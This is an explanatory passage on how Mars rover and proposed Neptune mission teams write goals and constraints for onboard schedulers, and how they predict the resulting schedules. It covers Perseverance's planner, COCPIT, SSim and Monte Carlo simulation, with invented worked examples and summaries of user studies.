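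A push can affect the activities that follow. If imaging before a drive runs long, the controller may keep pushing the drive back until its latest permitted start has passed. Chien advises giving the imaging a cutoff time, so that the software stops it while the drive can still begin.

The controller starts the same kind of command sequences that operators used before. These sequences pass through the same safety checks, which can still block a start that the controller has approved.

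### When remote science ends 13 minutes early

An invented example shows how these parts work together. Remote science is scheduled from 11:40 to 12:40, followed by a 90-minute drive. Operators allow the drive to start at any time from 12:00 to 13:30. The drive motors must be preheated first, which the planner expects to take 30 minutes. An activity has to end at least ten minutes early to trigger a new schedule.

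| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:40 | Remote science starts |
| 12:10 | The motor heaters switch on, so that the drive can start at 12:40 |
| 12:27:00 | Remote science ends 13 minutes early, and the planner starts a new schedule |
| 12:27:06 | The new schedule is ready, with the drive still at 12:40 because the heating table predicts that the motors will be warm then |
| 12:34 | The motors reach their operating temperature six minutes sooner than predicted, and the controller pulls the drive forward |
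| 14:04 | The drive ends, six minutes ahead of the original schedule |

Remote science finished 13 minutes early, but the drive started only six minutes early. It could not start at 12:27 because the motors were too cold, and the heaters had not come on earlier because at 12:10 there was no sign that remote science would finish ahead of time. If the temperatures had matched the forecast, the rover would have waited 13 minutes and started the drive at 12:40 as planned. On a colder day, the motors might not have been ready until 12:48. The controller would then have delayed the drive by eight minutes, even though remote science had finished early.

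An operator who looked only at how long remote science took would get all three outcomes wrong. The operator also needs the motor temperatures to explain the start of the drive.

### When the order of placement costs an activity

A second invented case involves two 60-minute observations, A and B, that use the same camera and cannot overlap. A has the higher priority and must run between 10:00 and 14:00, with a preferred start of 10:00. B must run between 10:00 and 11:15, so it has to start by 10:15. Neither needs heating, and the battery has plenty of charge.

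The planner considers A first. All start times from 10:00 to 13:00 pass its checks, and it chooses 10:00. It then tries B, but the camera is busy until 11:00, so it leaves B out.

| Order in the queue | 10:00 to 11:00 | 11:00 to 12:00 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A | Camera free | B does not run |
| B, then A | B | A | Both run |

The planner could have started A an hour later without losing anything, but it does not consider B when it places A. Rabideau and Benowitz acknowledged this weakness with a very similar example when they chose the method. When writing the plan, operators can avoid the problem by putting B ahead of A in the queue, or by giving A a later window or preferred time. But they have to notice the conflict first, and it may be much harder to see among dozens of activities.

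B could still run if something went wrong with A. For example, if A failed at 10:08:00, the planner would start a new schedule, and with a 60-second commit window B could begin at 10:09:00 and finish at 11:09:00. The data would then include an observation that the rover's first schedule had left out, even though every part of the software had worked correctly.

Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96% of optional activities ran successfully. This result depends partly on the operators, who decide which activities to offer the planner and in what order, so it does not show how well the method would handle a carelessly ordered plan.

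### Planners that repair or search

CASPER, the planner on EO-1 and IPEX, uses a method called iterative repair. It keeps a current plan, looks for conflicts in it, and changes the plan until it has removed them. If activities A and B conflict because both are scheduled for 10:00, a repair planner could move A to 11:00 and keep B, or it could delete B, depending on its rules for choosing between repairs. Operators therefore need to know those rules, and they cannot assume that a scheduled activity will stay in the plan at the same time, as EO-1's false power shortages showed.

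Other planners search through alternative schedules and pick the best by some measure. A search would find the order B then A if it ran long enough. But when two schedules score almost equally, a slightly warmer motor or fuller battery could make the planner pick the other one, and much of the day's schedule might change at once.

Perseverance's method is also sensitive to small changes, because a high-priority activity that no longer fits leaves room for others. But within one schedule, an activity cannot displace anything above it in the queue. If an activity is missing, operators can look for the cause in its constraints, the rover's state and the activities the planner placed before it.

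A different mission could reasonably accept less predictability. The proposed Europa Lander would have a fixed supply of energy for a mission of about 30 days and would be out of contact with Earth for half the time. It could not sleep to recharge, so it could not replace energy wasted by a poor schedule. *Analyzing the Efficacy of Flexible Execution, Replanning, and Plan Optimization* (Wang, Russino and colleagues) studies a system for that mission that executes plans flexibly, replans, and tries to improve the plan itself.

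How much operators can foresee depends on how many choices the task network leaves the planner, as well as on the planning method. JPL's MEXEC projects states and resources with the same timeline code as Perseverance's planner, and it can work on task networks that leave it many choices or hardly any. ASTERIA's task order was fixed, so its operators could predict the order of the whole plan before they sent it.

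## Agreeing on goals and writing them for the planner

A planner can schedule only what people have asked for, so a team has to agree on its goals and then write them in a form the software can use. Scientists often start a shift with a rough idea of what they want. When they write it down, they may leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention.

### How a rover team works out what it wants

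Chan and colleagues interviewed ten Mars operators by video about how teams reach agreement. Each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes, for about ten hours in all. Nine of the operators worked at JPL, and six had experience with both Curiosity and Perseverance. The researchers sorted passages about how people negotiate a plan into categories, keeping a category only if it applied in at least three cases. They identified 14 jobs that people do to bring a plan together and put them into three groups.

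The largest group, with 40.45% of the quotations, covers "bridge builders", who explain the scientists' wishes to the engineers and the engineers' limits to the scientists, and broker compromises. "Efficiency optimizers" (31.46%) keep the team to its priorities and deadlines, for instance by cutting a long list of options to a few that would fit. "Corporate knowledge gluers" (28.09%) keep everyone informed, including people who have missed recent shifts. One person may do several of these jobs.

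Much of this work depends on knowing one's colleagues. One operator gives only the facts to a colleague who likes to decide for herself, but gives a recommendation to another colleague. Another operator tries to foresee disagreements and proposes compromises early, so everyone gets something.

The percentages imply only about 90 quotations, and they measure how often a subject came up, not how much it helps. Seven of the ten operators had coordinating roles, so they were likely to talk about coordination. The missions created special roles for the work months after operations began, once the teams saw that they needed them, and this is better evidence that the work matters.

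According to the interviews, scientists begin forming a request with rough estimates of what they could observe and how much time and energy they will have. New data and engineers' simulations narrow the options, and the scientists find out what they prefer by comparing the plans that remain. Chan and colleagues call this "iterative comparison of possible futures". For example, a scientist who asks for a panorama of a cliff and a close look at a rock may not know which matters more until an engineer reports that only one will fit in the plan.

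Research on planning software usually starts after the goals have been set. *Planning under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (2013) describes a Mars rover whose tasks take unpredictable amounts of time and power, and defines the problem as finding the plan with the highest utility. It assumes that someone has already decided how much each result is worth. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011) includes a set of test problems called Rovers, in which the goals are supplied. In one version, the software has to achieve them with as few battery recharges as possible.

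Researchers can reasonably assume fixed goals when comparing algorithms. Chan and colleagues object to making the same assumption in operations, where people may not yet have the complete statement of intent that a tool requires at the outset. Some planning researchers agree. Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft*, acknowledge that people may be unable to state formally what they want or to see all the trade-offs.

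Hazelrig and colleagues, who helped build Perseverance's system, seem to take the opposite view. They report that users already know what they want and that "the trick is to get them to be upfront about it". But the two groups were probably looking at different decisions. Chan and colleagues studied how a team chooses its observations, while Hazelrig and colleagues needed to know when a chosen observation could run. A camera team may know which hours give good light, but under timed sequences it only had to supply one start time.

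A planning tool therefore has to accept a rough request early, show what resources it would use or what activities it would displace, and let people revise it easily. Perseverance's tool, COCPIT, does much of this. Deliz, Connell and colleagues explain in *COCPIT* that teams on earlier Mars missions shared screens, asked one person to make changes, and merged separate copies of the plan. With COCPIT, scientists and engineers in North America and Europe often spend the first half of a shift editing one plan together in their web browsers, where they immediately see each other's changes. A coordinator can then lock the plan so that nobody alters it after the final review.

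### Keeping the reason with the request

People need to know what a request is for to revise it sensibly, but on a rover mission, the person revising it may not have been on shift when it was proposed. *Science Intent Capture Architecture for Science Planning on The Mars 2020 Mission* (Schnadt, Stack Morgan and colleagues, 2022) describes how Perseverance's team records the reasons for its requests. Scientists write goals for a whole campaign and for each place where the rover stops to work. Under each goal, they write tasks that state what to observe, with what technique, and how the result would help. A goal might be to find out whether a layered outcrop formed in a lake, and one of its tasks might be to photograph the layers closely enough to measure the grains.

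The team revises these statements about a month ahead, five to seven sols ahead, and on the day of planning. That day, scientists match each task to particular activities and targets in COCPIT. The goal and task later appear with the images, so people analysing an image can see why the team wanted it. Schnadt and colleagues report that scientists were using the system to make decisions and hand work over between shifts, but they give no measure of whether the plans improved.

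The onboard planner gets none of this explanation. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) lists the fields that describe an activity in the plan file. They include its duration, power use, priority, time limits and dependencies, but not its purpose. If the close-up of the layers does not fit, the planner cannot look for another observation that would answer the same question, so the team has to do that in its next plan.

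### Campaigns, metrics and task networks

In JPL's design for the imagined Neptune mission, people state their intent at several levels, starting with the campaign. Vaquero and colleagues define a campaign as a coordinated set of observations that address particular science objectives. A campaign to study Triton's plumes would contain goals such as monitoring a site for activity. A goal can also be a state that the spacecraft should reach.

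Each campaign has metrics for its progress. Castano and colleagues give the example of a campaign that is complete when the spacecraft has observed ten plumes, so each plume counts for 10%. Engineers can similarly set valid ranges, for example for resource use. The tool provides templates for common measures, and scientists can supply their own program when measuring progress requires analysing images. The later version of the design links each metric to a science question, so the team can track progress on the question as well as the number of observations.

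People also give estimates for things they are unsure of, such as how many plumes will be active or how likely a camera is to fail, as probability distributions or simple percentages. Simulations later use these estimates.

The relationships between goals may be the hardest part to write down, because teams usually discuss them without recording them explicitly. A team on Earth can wait until it sees a plume to decide whether photographing it is worth leaving a gap in the map. If the spacecraft has to respond during a flyby, the team must decide beforehand which goal has priority. The team can then write a conditional goal, such as monitoring the site with the wide-angle camera and, if the software detects a plume, photographing it with the narrow-angle camera.

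Software then converts the goals into a task network. Each task has conditions that must hold before, during or after it, effects on the spacecraft, limits on time and resources, a priority, and any required order. Large tasks break down into smaller ones. Scientists can select a site on a three-dimensional model of Triton, see the area an image would cover, and add the observation to a campaign without writing any of the network themselves. Engineers can edit the network directly and merge contributions from different teams, much as programmers merge changes to code.

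The finished network is the main file that goes to the spacecraft. The metrics and uncertainty estimates mainly help people on the ground judge a plan, so a metric affects what the spacecraft does only if someone accounts for it when setting the tasks and priorities.

Castano and colleagues tested the design with six people over three days, using mock-ups of the tools. Two of the six belonged to the project and already knew the scenario. With timed sequences, a team has to cut observations until the plan fits. The participants instead included more observations than would fit, ranked them, and negotiated how likely each was to run. One participant explained that the highest-priority observations would almost certainly run and the lowest almost certainly would not, but nobody could be sure where the cutoff would fall.

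Ranking suits a team that is still working out what it wants, because it postpones cuts that may turn out to be unnecessary. But it can also hide a refusal, because a scientist whose observation is last on the list may have almost no chance of getting data, even though the observation is in the plan.

The participants worked mostly from timelines and paid less attention to the task network diagram. That was good enough for a simple scenario. But the planner works from the network, not the timeline, so in a larger plan people could overlook a missing condition if the nominal timeline looked right.

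### What Perseverance's teams enter in COCPIT

Mars teams were writing constraints long before a rover did its own scheduling. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the Spirit and Opportunity teams used a constraint editor with planning software on the ground for most of that mission. Curiosity's planning tool also has fields for constraints, which its team uses occasionally. If a schedule met every constraint but still looked wrong, people could change it before uplink. They can't do that when the rover schedules onboard, so missing constraints matter more.

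At first, Perseverance's team scheduled every block of activity for an exact time. COCPIT could already accept constraints, so operators could practise writing them. They did so for three types of plan in an exercise in April 2023, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025). The mission adopted constraint-based planning on 25 August, six weeks before the onboard planner took over.

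Engineers maintain a dictionary of activity types, with formulas for duration, energy use and data volume, so nobody has to describe an activity from scratch. If a scientist asks for more frames or a higher resolution, COCPIT recalculates how long the imaging will take. The team also keeps templates that combine related activities and include default constraints. Instrument specialists edit the details of their own activities, while coordinators set the timing and order of larger blocks.

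| Entry | What the team specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | Earliest start and latest end, as a Mars time or relative to sunrise, noon or sunset | Finish an hour before sunset |
| Dependency | What must have happened to another activity | Start after the drive has succeeded |
| Resource claim | Equipment that another activity cannot use at the same time | The mast |
| Heating need | Parts that must be warm | The mast and camera |
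| Cutoff | When the software must stop the activity if it is still running | Stop imaging in time for the drive |
| Optional status | Whether the plan can do without the activity | A film of dust devils |

COCPIT checks the time limits and dependencies against one another and warns people about contradictions. For example, if someone lengthens a drive so much that the imaging after it no longer fits before the decisional pass, a warning appears on the timeline. Ground software also adds some constraints automatically, such as those that keep incompatible activities out of communication passes. But COCPIT cannot warn about a conflict with a condition that nobody has entered.

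### One request, written two ways

Suppose scientists ask the team to photograph the rover's new surroundings after a drive, in good light, so they can choose targets the next day. Deliz and colleagues use a similar request to explain COCPIT's constraints. The table shows how a team could enter the scientists' request in COCPIT and how it might look as a task network. The details of the network and all the times are invented.

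| Part of the request | In COCPIT | As a task network |
|---|---|---|
| After the drive | Dependency on the drive's success | Condition before the start: the drive is complete |
| Photograph the surroundings | 35-minute imaging activity that claims the mast and needs mast and camera heating | 35-minute task that uses the mast; the camera must stay warm throughout |
| In good light | Window ends an hour before sunset | Latest end an hour before sunset |
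| To choose targets the next day | Must finish before the decisional pass | Must finish before the decisional pass; a metric counts images that reach Earth before the next shift |

The first three parts are fairly easy to translate. The last is harder because the scientists did not mention a relay pass. Someone has to know which pass will deliver the images in time and turn the scientists' reason into a deadline. A language model could draft these entries from the request, but it would also need to know which pass to use.

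Suppose the team forgets that deadline. The drive is expected to end at 15:00, the decisional pass runs from 16:00 to 16:15, and sunset is at 18:15. On most sols the rover takes its pictures straight after the drive and they reach Earth in time, so nobody notices the mistake. Then one drive lasts until 15:40. The imaging no longer fits before the pass and cannot run during it, so the planner schedules it from 16:15 to 16:50. This meets every constraint in the plan, because the drive has finished and the light is still good. But the pictures miss the pass, and the scientists start their next shift without what they need to choose targets.

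If the team added only the deadline, the planner would leave the pictures out, because the drive ends at 15:40 and there would be no valid start time for imaging. The team also needs to give the drive a cutoff, perhaps at 15:20, which would shorten the drive but leave 40 minutes before the pass. The scientists may not have considered, until asked, whether they would rather have late pictures than none. If they would, the team has to provide for that too, perhaps with a second imaging activity after the pass.

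Even "after the drive" is ambiguous. The dependency in the table requires the drive to succeed. If an error stopped the drive, the planner would leave out the pictures, just when the team might most want to see where the rover had ended up. Parjan and Gaines list other conditions the planner accepts, including one that lets an activity go ahead whether the earlier one succeeded or failed. People writing the plan file have to choose between these conditions, though they rarely need to make the distinction in conversation.

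In the Neptune design, a metric could expose the missing deadline before uplink. If simulations included some long drives, fewer images would arrive in time, even though every schedule met its constraints. The team would need to have chosen a metric that counted only the images that arrived in time, because a count of all the images taken would include the late ones.

### Windows that are too tight or too loose

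People used to choosing exact start times may set windows that are too narrow. When a long preheat makes an activity miss its window, Hazelrig and colleagues call this a "nuisance" drop because nothing is wrong with the rover or the activity. The ground software adds its helper activities automatically because they thought it would be a "nightmare" to train the whole team to watch for such cases consistently. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes a separate tool that shows people which constraints kept an activity out of a schedule and how they might relax them.

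Windows that are too wide cause a different problem. An operator might enter 10:00 to 15:00 for an observation that would be best around noon but acceptable at any time in that range. Hazelrig and colleagues tell users to expect activities to start as early as their windows allow nine times out of ten, so the observation would probably start at 10:00, when it might need more heating than at noon. An experienced operator might expect the rover to wait for a warmer hour, but the planner does not minimise heating or waking time.

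The planner's software can aim for a preferred start time, but Waldram lists this among the features that Perseverance's team has not enabled and does not intend to enable. To get the observation at noon, the operator has to start the window at noon, which rules out the earlier hours even on sols when only those hours are free. Hazelrig and colleagues would rather have ground software than operators look for ways to save energy within the windows people have set.

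Windows become harder to set when several observations form one block, because the planner schedules the block as a single activity. At first, the ground software allowed a block to run only while all its observations' windows overlapped. For example, three 20-minute observations might have windows of 10:00 to 14:00, 12:00 to 16:00 and 13:30 to 17:30. These overlap only from 13:30 to 14:00, so the one-hour block would not fit. Yet if the block started at 13:00, each observation would run within its own window.

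Hazelrig and colleagues had chosen the strict rule to avoid breaking promises to the science and instrument teams and losing their trust. In practice the rule felt "draconian". The teams agreed to a looser rule that was easier to use and should work 99% of the time.

Meanwhile, Waldram's team was assuring scientists that the planner could adjust the timing of their activities, but that they still controlled the content and the allowed times. The looser rule slightly weakens that assurance, since an observation could presumably run outside its window on rare occasions. The teams accepted this knowingly, which is better than having engineers decide it for them. But a 1% risk may be trivial for a routine weather measurement and serious for an observation that depends on the angle of the Sun, so a single rule may not suit every request.

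### Features that operators do not get

Connell and colleagues note that the flight software supports more complex constraints than COCPIT offers its users. They learned that adding features does not always improve software, because operators have to keep them all in mind. A complicated option takes up planning time even when it works, and a wrong entry could change what the rover does.

More broadly, Waldram says the team weighed each feature's usefulness against the effort of testing it and preparing people to use it. The team left off complex combinations of dependencies because they were not worth that effort. It left off "switch groups", which would let operators offer several versions of an activity and have the planner choose one, for the same reason.

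These decisions limit what operators can ask for. A scientist might want a 40-minute panorama if there is time and a 15-minute one if there isn't. A switch group could express that directly. Without one, the team can request the short version and make the rest a separate optional activity, but the two parts may then run hours apart, in different light. The team can also choose one version in advance, but it then risks losing the whole panorama if it picks the long one, or getting less than the rover could have done if it picks the short one.

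A team can sometimes get much of the benefit of a feature that is turned off in another way, as it does with drives. Operators often want the rover to go as far as it can, but the general feature for extending activities is also off. Instead, they let the drive start as soon as the motors are warm and set a late cutoff. The command sequence can stop the drive sooner if the battery gets too low. Anyone checking how long the drive may last therefore has to read both the plan file and the sequence, because each contains part of the request.

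Neither account includes a trial comparing operators who used the full set of features with operators who used the reduced set. The case for leaving features out rests on the team's experience and the effort of testing, and it is strongest for features that people would seldom use. It is weaker for preferred start times, because the planner tends to start activities early and operators often have to work around this.

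### Optional activities that nearly always run

Atmospheric observations make good optional activities because scientists repeat many of them at about the same time each day, and missing one usually does little harm. Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran and estimated that they added about 7.7% to the number of other activities.

Waldram describes a film of dust devils that ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for filming them. The scientist was delighted and wrote that "'optional' is our friend". The planner had no information about when dust devils were likely to appear. It moved the film because there was room for it, and would have done the same if the earlier time had been worse. If the scientists care about the time, they still have to specify a time window.

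Operators also use the optional label to get around their own energy forecasts. The power model on the ground is pessimistic and often predicts too little charge for everything the team wants. Optional activities do not count against the predicted charge, so the team can add them to a plan that already appears full. On board, the planner starts from the battery's actual charge and often finds enough energy for them. Hazelrig and colleagues list this under "Lie" in a set of useful tricks called "Lie, Cheat, and Steal".

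The trick is safer than it sounds, because the planner still enforces the battery limits and schedules mandatory activities first. But it gives the label "optional" two meanings. Some optional activities are extras that nobody would miss much, while others are activities the team wants and expects to get despite the forecast. The planner treats both the same. Since nearly all optional activities run, people could easily start to count on the second kind, even though the plan allows the planner to drop them on a cold sol.

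A more accurate power model would let the team make those activities mandatory and label only real extras as optional. As of March 2025, Hazelrig and colleagues were still trying to reconcile three different power models. The rover's power source also produces less electricity each year, so records from sols with spare energy may be a poor guide to how often optional activities will fit later in the mission.

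## Predicting what the spacecraft may do

Operators can't know from a finished plan exactly what the spacecraft will do, but they can get a good idea before uplink by running the planner on the ground with a simulated spacecraft. Each run shows one way the day could go. In Monte Carlo simulation, operators do thousands of runs under slightly different conditions to estimate how likely each outcome is. JPL's design for the imagined Neptune mission relies on this method. Perseverance's team also meant to simulate many possible futures but settled on simulating the most likely one.

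### How Monte Carlo prediction works

In the Neptune design, scientists first get a rough preview. When they change a goal, a copy of the MEXEC planner on the ground works through the most likely scenario and shows whether the plan still fits. Once the team accepts the preview, it moves on to the full prediction:

1. People state what could vary, and by how much. A mapping task might take 35 minutes, give or take a few, while a camera might have a 1% chance of resetting and a plume a 30% chance of being active. Power draw and data volume can vary too.
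2. Software draws a random value for each of these, which gives one complete scenario. In one scenario, mapping takes 38 minutes, the camera works normally and the plume is active.
3. A simulator plays out the scenario while the planner makes its own decisions. The simulator keeps track of the spacecraft's position, orientation, temperature, power and storage, and includes a stand-in for the software that detects plumes.
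4. The software stores the results in a database. After many runs, it groups similar outcomes into clusters and lists them from most to least likely.
5. The team looks for outcomes it wants to avoid, changes the goals or priorities, and runs the simulations again. Arrows on the screen mark the outcomes that have become more or less likely.

Each run covers many hours of flight, and Castano and colleagues note that they can speed up a run only so much, so they queue the scenarios and have many computers work through the queue at once. They designed the system for anything from a handful of runs to hundreds of thousands.

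An invented flyby shows what the runs might contain. The camera is available for 60 minutes. The highest-priority goal is a 15-minute follow-up of a new plume, if the software detects one. The next goals are 20 minutes on a northern site and 20 minutes on a southern site. The planner starts the southern site only if at least 20 minutes remain.

| Run | New plume | Other events | Time gone before the southern site | Observations made |
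|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inactive | None | 19 minutes | North and south |
| 2 | Active | None | 35 minutes | Plume, north and south |
| 3 | Active | Plume and northern observations run long | 41 minutes | Plume and north |
| 4 | Active | Camera resets and loses 20 minutes | 53 minutes | Plume and north |

Runs 3 and 4 produce the same observations for different reasons. The team could prevent the loss in run 3 by trimming a minute or two from the northern observation, but that would not help in run 4, where the camera resets. The tool that Castano and colleagues described in 2023 can cluster runs by anomalies as well as by the goals achieved, so people could tell the two runs apart.

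Another screen extends the simulations to all the remaining flybys. A new goal that looks harmless on the next flyby might use time that a long campaign needs, and the screen shows how the goal would change the campaign's chance of success.

Teams can also use Monte Carlo runs to choose a planner's settings. Chi, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) simulated many possible days to search for good priorities for a scheduler like Perseverance's, and the priorities they found gave better results than those assigned by fixed rules. Such a search could catch ordering problems like the one with observations A and B.

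### How many runs a team needs

The predictions in JPL's first user study covered 10,000 scenarios. If an outcome has a true probability *p* in the simulated world, the share of *n* independent runs with that outcome estimates *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a 2% outcome and 10,000 runs, this is √(0.02 × 0.98/10,000), or 0.14 percentage points. The outcome should appear in about 200 runs, and the estimate would usually fall between 1.7% and 2.3%.

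Smaller sets of runs can miss a rare outcome. If an outcome occurs in 2% of runs, the chance that it never appears in 100 runs is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A team needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If an outcome never appears in any run, the team can still put an upper limit on how common it is. With 10,000 runs, that limit is about 0.03% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, a set of 10,000 runs would include at least one case more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of runs approximates the limit.

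| Runs | Chance of missing a 2% outcome | Standard error for a 70% outcome | Upper limit for an outcome that never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 10 points | 14% |
| 100 | 13% | 4.6 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 1.4 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Almost zero | 0.5 points | 0.03% |

The number of runs a team needs therefore depends on what it wants to learn. A hundred runs are plenty if the team wants to tell a scientist that an observation has roughly a 70% chance of taking place. But even if 10,000 runs produce no serious fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300, which may be too high if the fault could end the mission.

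Lowering that limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs. A team can avoid some of these runs by concentrating on scenarios likely to cause trouble. *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Chien and colleagues, 2023) describes software that learns to predict outcomes so it can choose samples more efficiently. A team that picks difficult scenarios has to correct for that choice before reading the counts as probabilities.

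All these figures describe the simulated world and don't account for errors in the model. Suppose a team assumes that each of three plumes has a 27% chance of being active, independently of the others. All three will then be active in about 2% of runs. If the true chance for each plume is 40%, the probability that all three are active is 6.4%. The error is more than four percentage points, about 30 times the standard error from 10,000 runs, and more runs would not reduce it. Wrongly assuming independence could cause an even larger error. If the plumes were always active together, all three would be active 27% of the time.

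A fault that nobody has put in the model will never appear, however many times the team runs it. Vaquero and colleagues accept that people cannot anticipate every situation the spacecraft will meet. Their design lets the team update its estimates after each flyby, which should help with quantities such as how long plumes last, but it helps much less with the first flyby, when the team knows least.

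### The Neptune user study

Castano and colleagues ran a three-day study with six participants to learn how scientists would react to uncertain conflicts over resources, and whether operators would accept a plan without a fixed outcome. Two participants, an investigation scientist and an autonomy engineer (a specialist in the onboard planner), came from the design team. The other four were a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer from JPL flight projects.

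A facilitator operated the click-through mock-ups at the participants' request. This prompted participants to discuss what information they needed and why, but it could not show whether they could have used the tools on their own. The researchers transcribed the sessions, collected survey answers in daily journals and grouped related remarks into themes.

The participants began with data showing an unexpected plume on Triton. Observing it again would conflict with the existing plan, and the plume might no longer be active at the next flyby. The participants wrote a goal, with guidance from the researchers, to photograph the plume only if the onboard software detected it again. They then reviewed the simulations and approved the plan.

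On the simulated flyby, the plume was still active and the spacecraft photographed it. The researchers had also added a camera reset, so the spacecraft photographed only the lower-priority target of those already in the plan. They chose this result to test the participants' trust, and the test was demanding because the spacecraft seemed to have ignored the ranking. The camera could have been resetting while the more important target was in view, which would explain the missing photograph. Castano and colleagues describe how the participants investigated the flyby, but they do not report whether the reset changed anyone's trust.

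The clearest findings came from the planning sessions. Participants saw rough predictions first and the results of the 10,000 scenarios later. They initially assumed that the spacecraft could not make all three observations they wanted and had a lively discussion about which to favour. The later results showed a 2% chance of getting all three. One scientist pointed out that a real team could argue for a month about what to give up before learning that it might not have to give up anything.

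A 2% chance would not have settled the argument, because the team would still have needed a ranking for the other 98% of cases. But the team would have had about 200 runs showing how everything could fit, and might have found a way to make that happen more often. A set of only 150 runs would probably have included a few examples, so the team could have had some of this information much sooner. Castano and colleagues planned to bring more simulation into the early discussions. They might also need to change how the tool presents its results, because it lists outcomes from most to least likely and would put an excellent but improbable one near the bottom.

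Another scientist agreed to add a new observation, and the chance of getting their own fell from almost 100% to 70%. Their observation was still likely to run, but the scientist felt that the change had compromised it. The group discussed several compromises, including ways to relax the plan without using autonomy. The scientist would have pushed harder if this had been the last chance to photograph the original targets.

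That reaction seems reasonable. The scientist cannot tell from the 70% figure what the mission gains in the other 30% of cases. If nearly all of those cases include a successful observation of the new plume, the mission is exchanging one observation for another. If many of them end with neither observation, the plan needs more work. Scientists therefore need to see which observations succeed together, as well as the chance that each one succeeds.

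The predictions also changed how people negotiated. Once participants had ranked their observations, they used the clusters to discuss roughly how far down the list the spacecraft would get. They started with the summary of all outcomes, looked for cases that came close to a power or time limit, and then opened individual timelines to see why. This worked well with a small plan, but the researchers expect more complicated plans to produce 20 or more clusters and said they needed better ways to group the results.

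Some scientists were uneasy about basing decisions on models of poorly understood places, and called the estimates somewhat arbitrary and possibly contentious. The mission planner replied, "Such is planning", and the autonomy engineer expected the estimates to improve during the mission. Both points are fair, but a team could easily argue over a plume's assumed probability because it affects whose observation is likely to run. Testing a range of assumptions would show whether the disagreement matters. If the same plan ranks first whether the plume's probability is 20% or 50%, the scientists do not need to agree on the number.

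The study revealed several problems with the design, but with six participants and one guided scenario, it cannot show how common those problems would be. It had no comparison group using timed sequences or a single forecast, so we can't tell whether Monte Carlo predictions led to better plans. The designers also ran the evaluation, and two of the six participants came from their team.

### A larger simulation

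*Operations for Autonomy* (Verma, Ingham and colleagues, 2022) describes JPL's next, harder exercise, in which eight JPL scientists and operators worked through two simulated Triton flybys, with two full downlink sessions. Goals competed and instruments conflicted, so the planner made some unintuitive choices, and participants had several anomalies to investigate. A poster on the planning side of the project (Vaquero, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes two complete cycles of planning and analysis, with observations of plumes, storms, gravity and magnetic fields. The exercise appears to be the design simulation that Castano and colleagues reported in 2023.

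Verma and colleagues and Vaquero and colleagues report that the tools supported the necessary tasks and helped users gain trust. Castano and colleagues write that the results "largely validated" the proposed workflow and tools. This study is better evidence than the first because it included more anomalies and a second flyby, which people had to plan using what they had learned from the previous one.

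But the participants again used mock-ups, and these accounts don't report error rates, planning times, results from a comparison group, or whether users could tell a good prediction from a bad one. A general increase in trust would be useful only where the predictions were right. A stronger test would include some runs with a wrong model and record how often participants noticed.

The project also found that a tool is much harder to adopt if its users must build new models for it (Rossi, Verma and colleagues, 2023, *Operations for Autonomy*). This is a major obstacle especially for Monte Carlo prediction, which needs a model of the spacecraft and its surroundings and estimates of how much both can vary. Of the planning tools, Vaquero and colleagues (2023) list the task network editor as already in use on other projects, including CADRE, but do not list the prediction tool.

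### Why Perseverance's team simulates one day

Hazelrig and colleagues call the original idea for checking Perseverance's plans "Simulate the Multiverse". The team would have simulated many ways a plan could go, changed the plan to avoid bad outcomes, and then approved it. The team replaced this with a shorter process, in which it simulates the most likely setup and reacts to real problems.

The team uses two programs to predict what the rover may do. The first, Copilot, is a scheduler on the ground that uses the same underlying algorithms as the onboard planner. It runs on much faster computers, so it can do more work before and after building the schedule. Since landing, the team has used Copilot to add wake-ups, shutdowns and heating to its plans. Copilot now also has more freedom to schedule activities within the constraints that people enter in COCPIT, and it generates the plan file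 for the rover. If an activity does not fit, the team can usually find out at this stage and fix the plan.

SSim then simulates the sol. According to Connell and colleagues, it uses real modules of the rover's flight software and starts from the rover's latest data. It checks the plan file, builds a schedule, and simulates the activities and any rescheduling. Its output resembles the data the rover sends back, so engineers can review simulated and real sols with the same display. Hazelrig and colleagues consider a simulator of this quality essential for any mission with an onboard planner, and they advise starting work on the ground system earlier than usual.

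Even so, SSim cannot reproduce the coming sol exactly.

| | In SSim | On the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Predicted charge | Measured charge |
| Temperature | Predictions only | Predictions, which the rover corrects with measurements |
| Activity durations | Simulated, with some differences from flight | Actual |
| New schedules | Sometimes at different points, because the durations differ | When real events differ enough from the schedule |

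In the earlier example, remote science ended 13 minutes early and the motors warmed up faster than expected, so the drive began at 12:34. If SSim had used the expected duration and temperatures, it would have predicted a start at 12:40. That prediction would have been six minutes late, but the team would still have been right about what the rover would do that day.

Other differences are harder to foresee. Limits in the rover's hardware and existing software forced engineers to add workarounds to the planner's heating model. These reduce the margins, sometimes below zero, and operators cannot see them. Hazelrig and colleagues joke that the rover therefore sometimes seems to disobey the laws of physics. Unreconciled power models add further errors. Running SSim 10,000 times would not remove any of these errors, because every run would share them.

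The team simulates only one day mainly because its planning rules and constraints already limit how much a sol can vary. The rover's design and usual operation narrow the possibilities further. Most of its cameras work in daylight. Three instruments share the mast and its heating, and three more share the turret on the arm. The arm instruments cannot be placed on a target while the mast is in use, which rules out many combinations. The team also promises not to schedule blind drives at midnight, so it does not have to prepare for the heating they would need.

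Time is another reason. The team prepares a one-sol plan in under six hours, and studying extra outcomes would use part of that time. Computers could do the runs, but someone would still have to decide whether any of the bad outcomes were serious enough to justify changing the plan, and on most sols probably none would be.

The team also relies on safeguards besides the prediction. Engineers write command sequences that can cope with some changes, the flight software resolves conflicts between commands, and fault responses can stop activities if something goes wrong. With these safeguards, the team can send a plan without examining every way the day could unfold.

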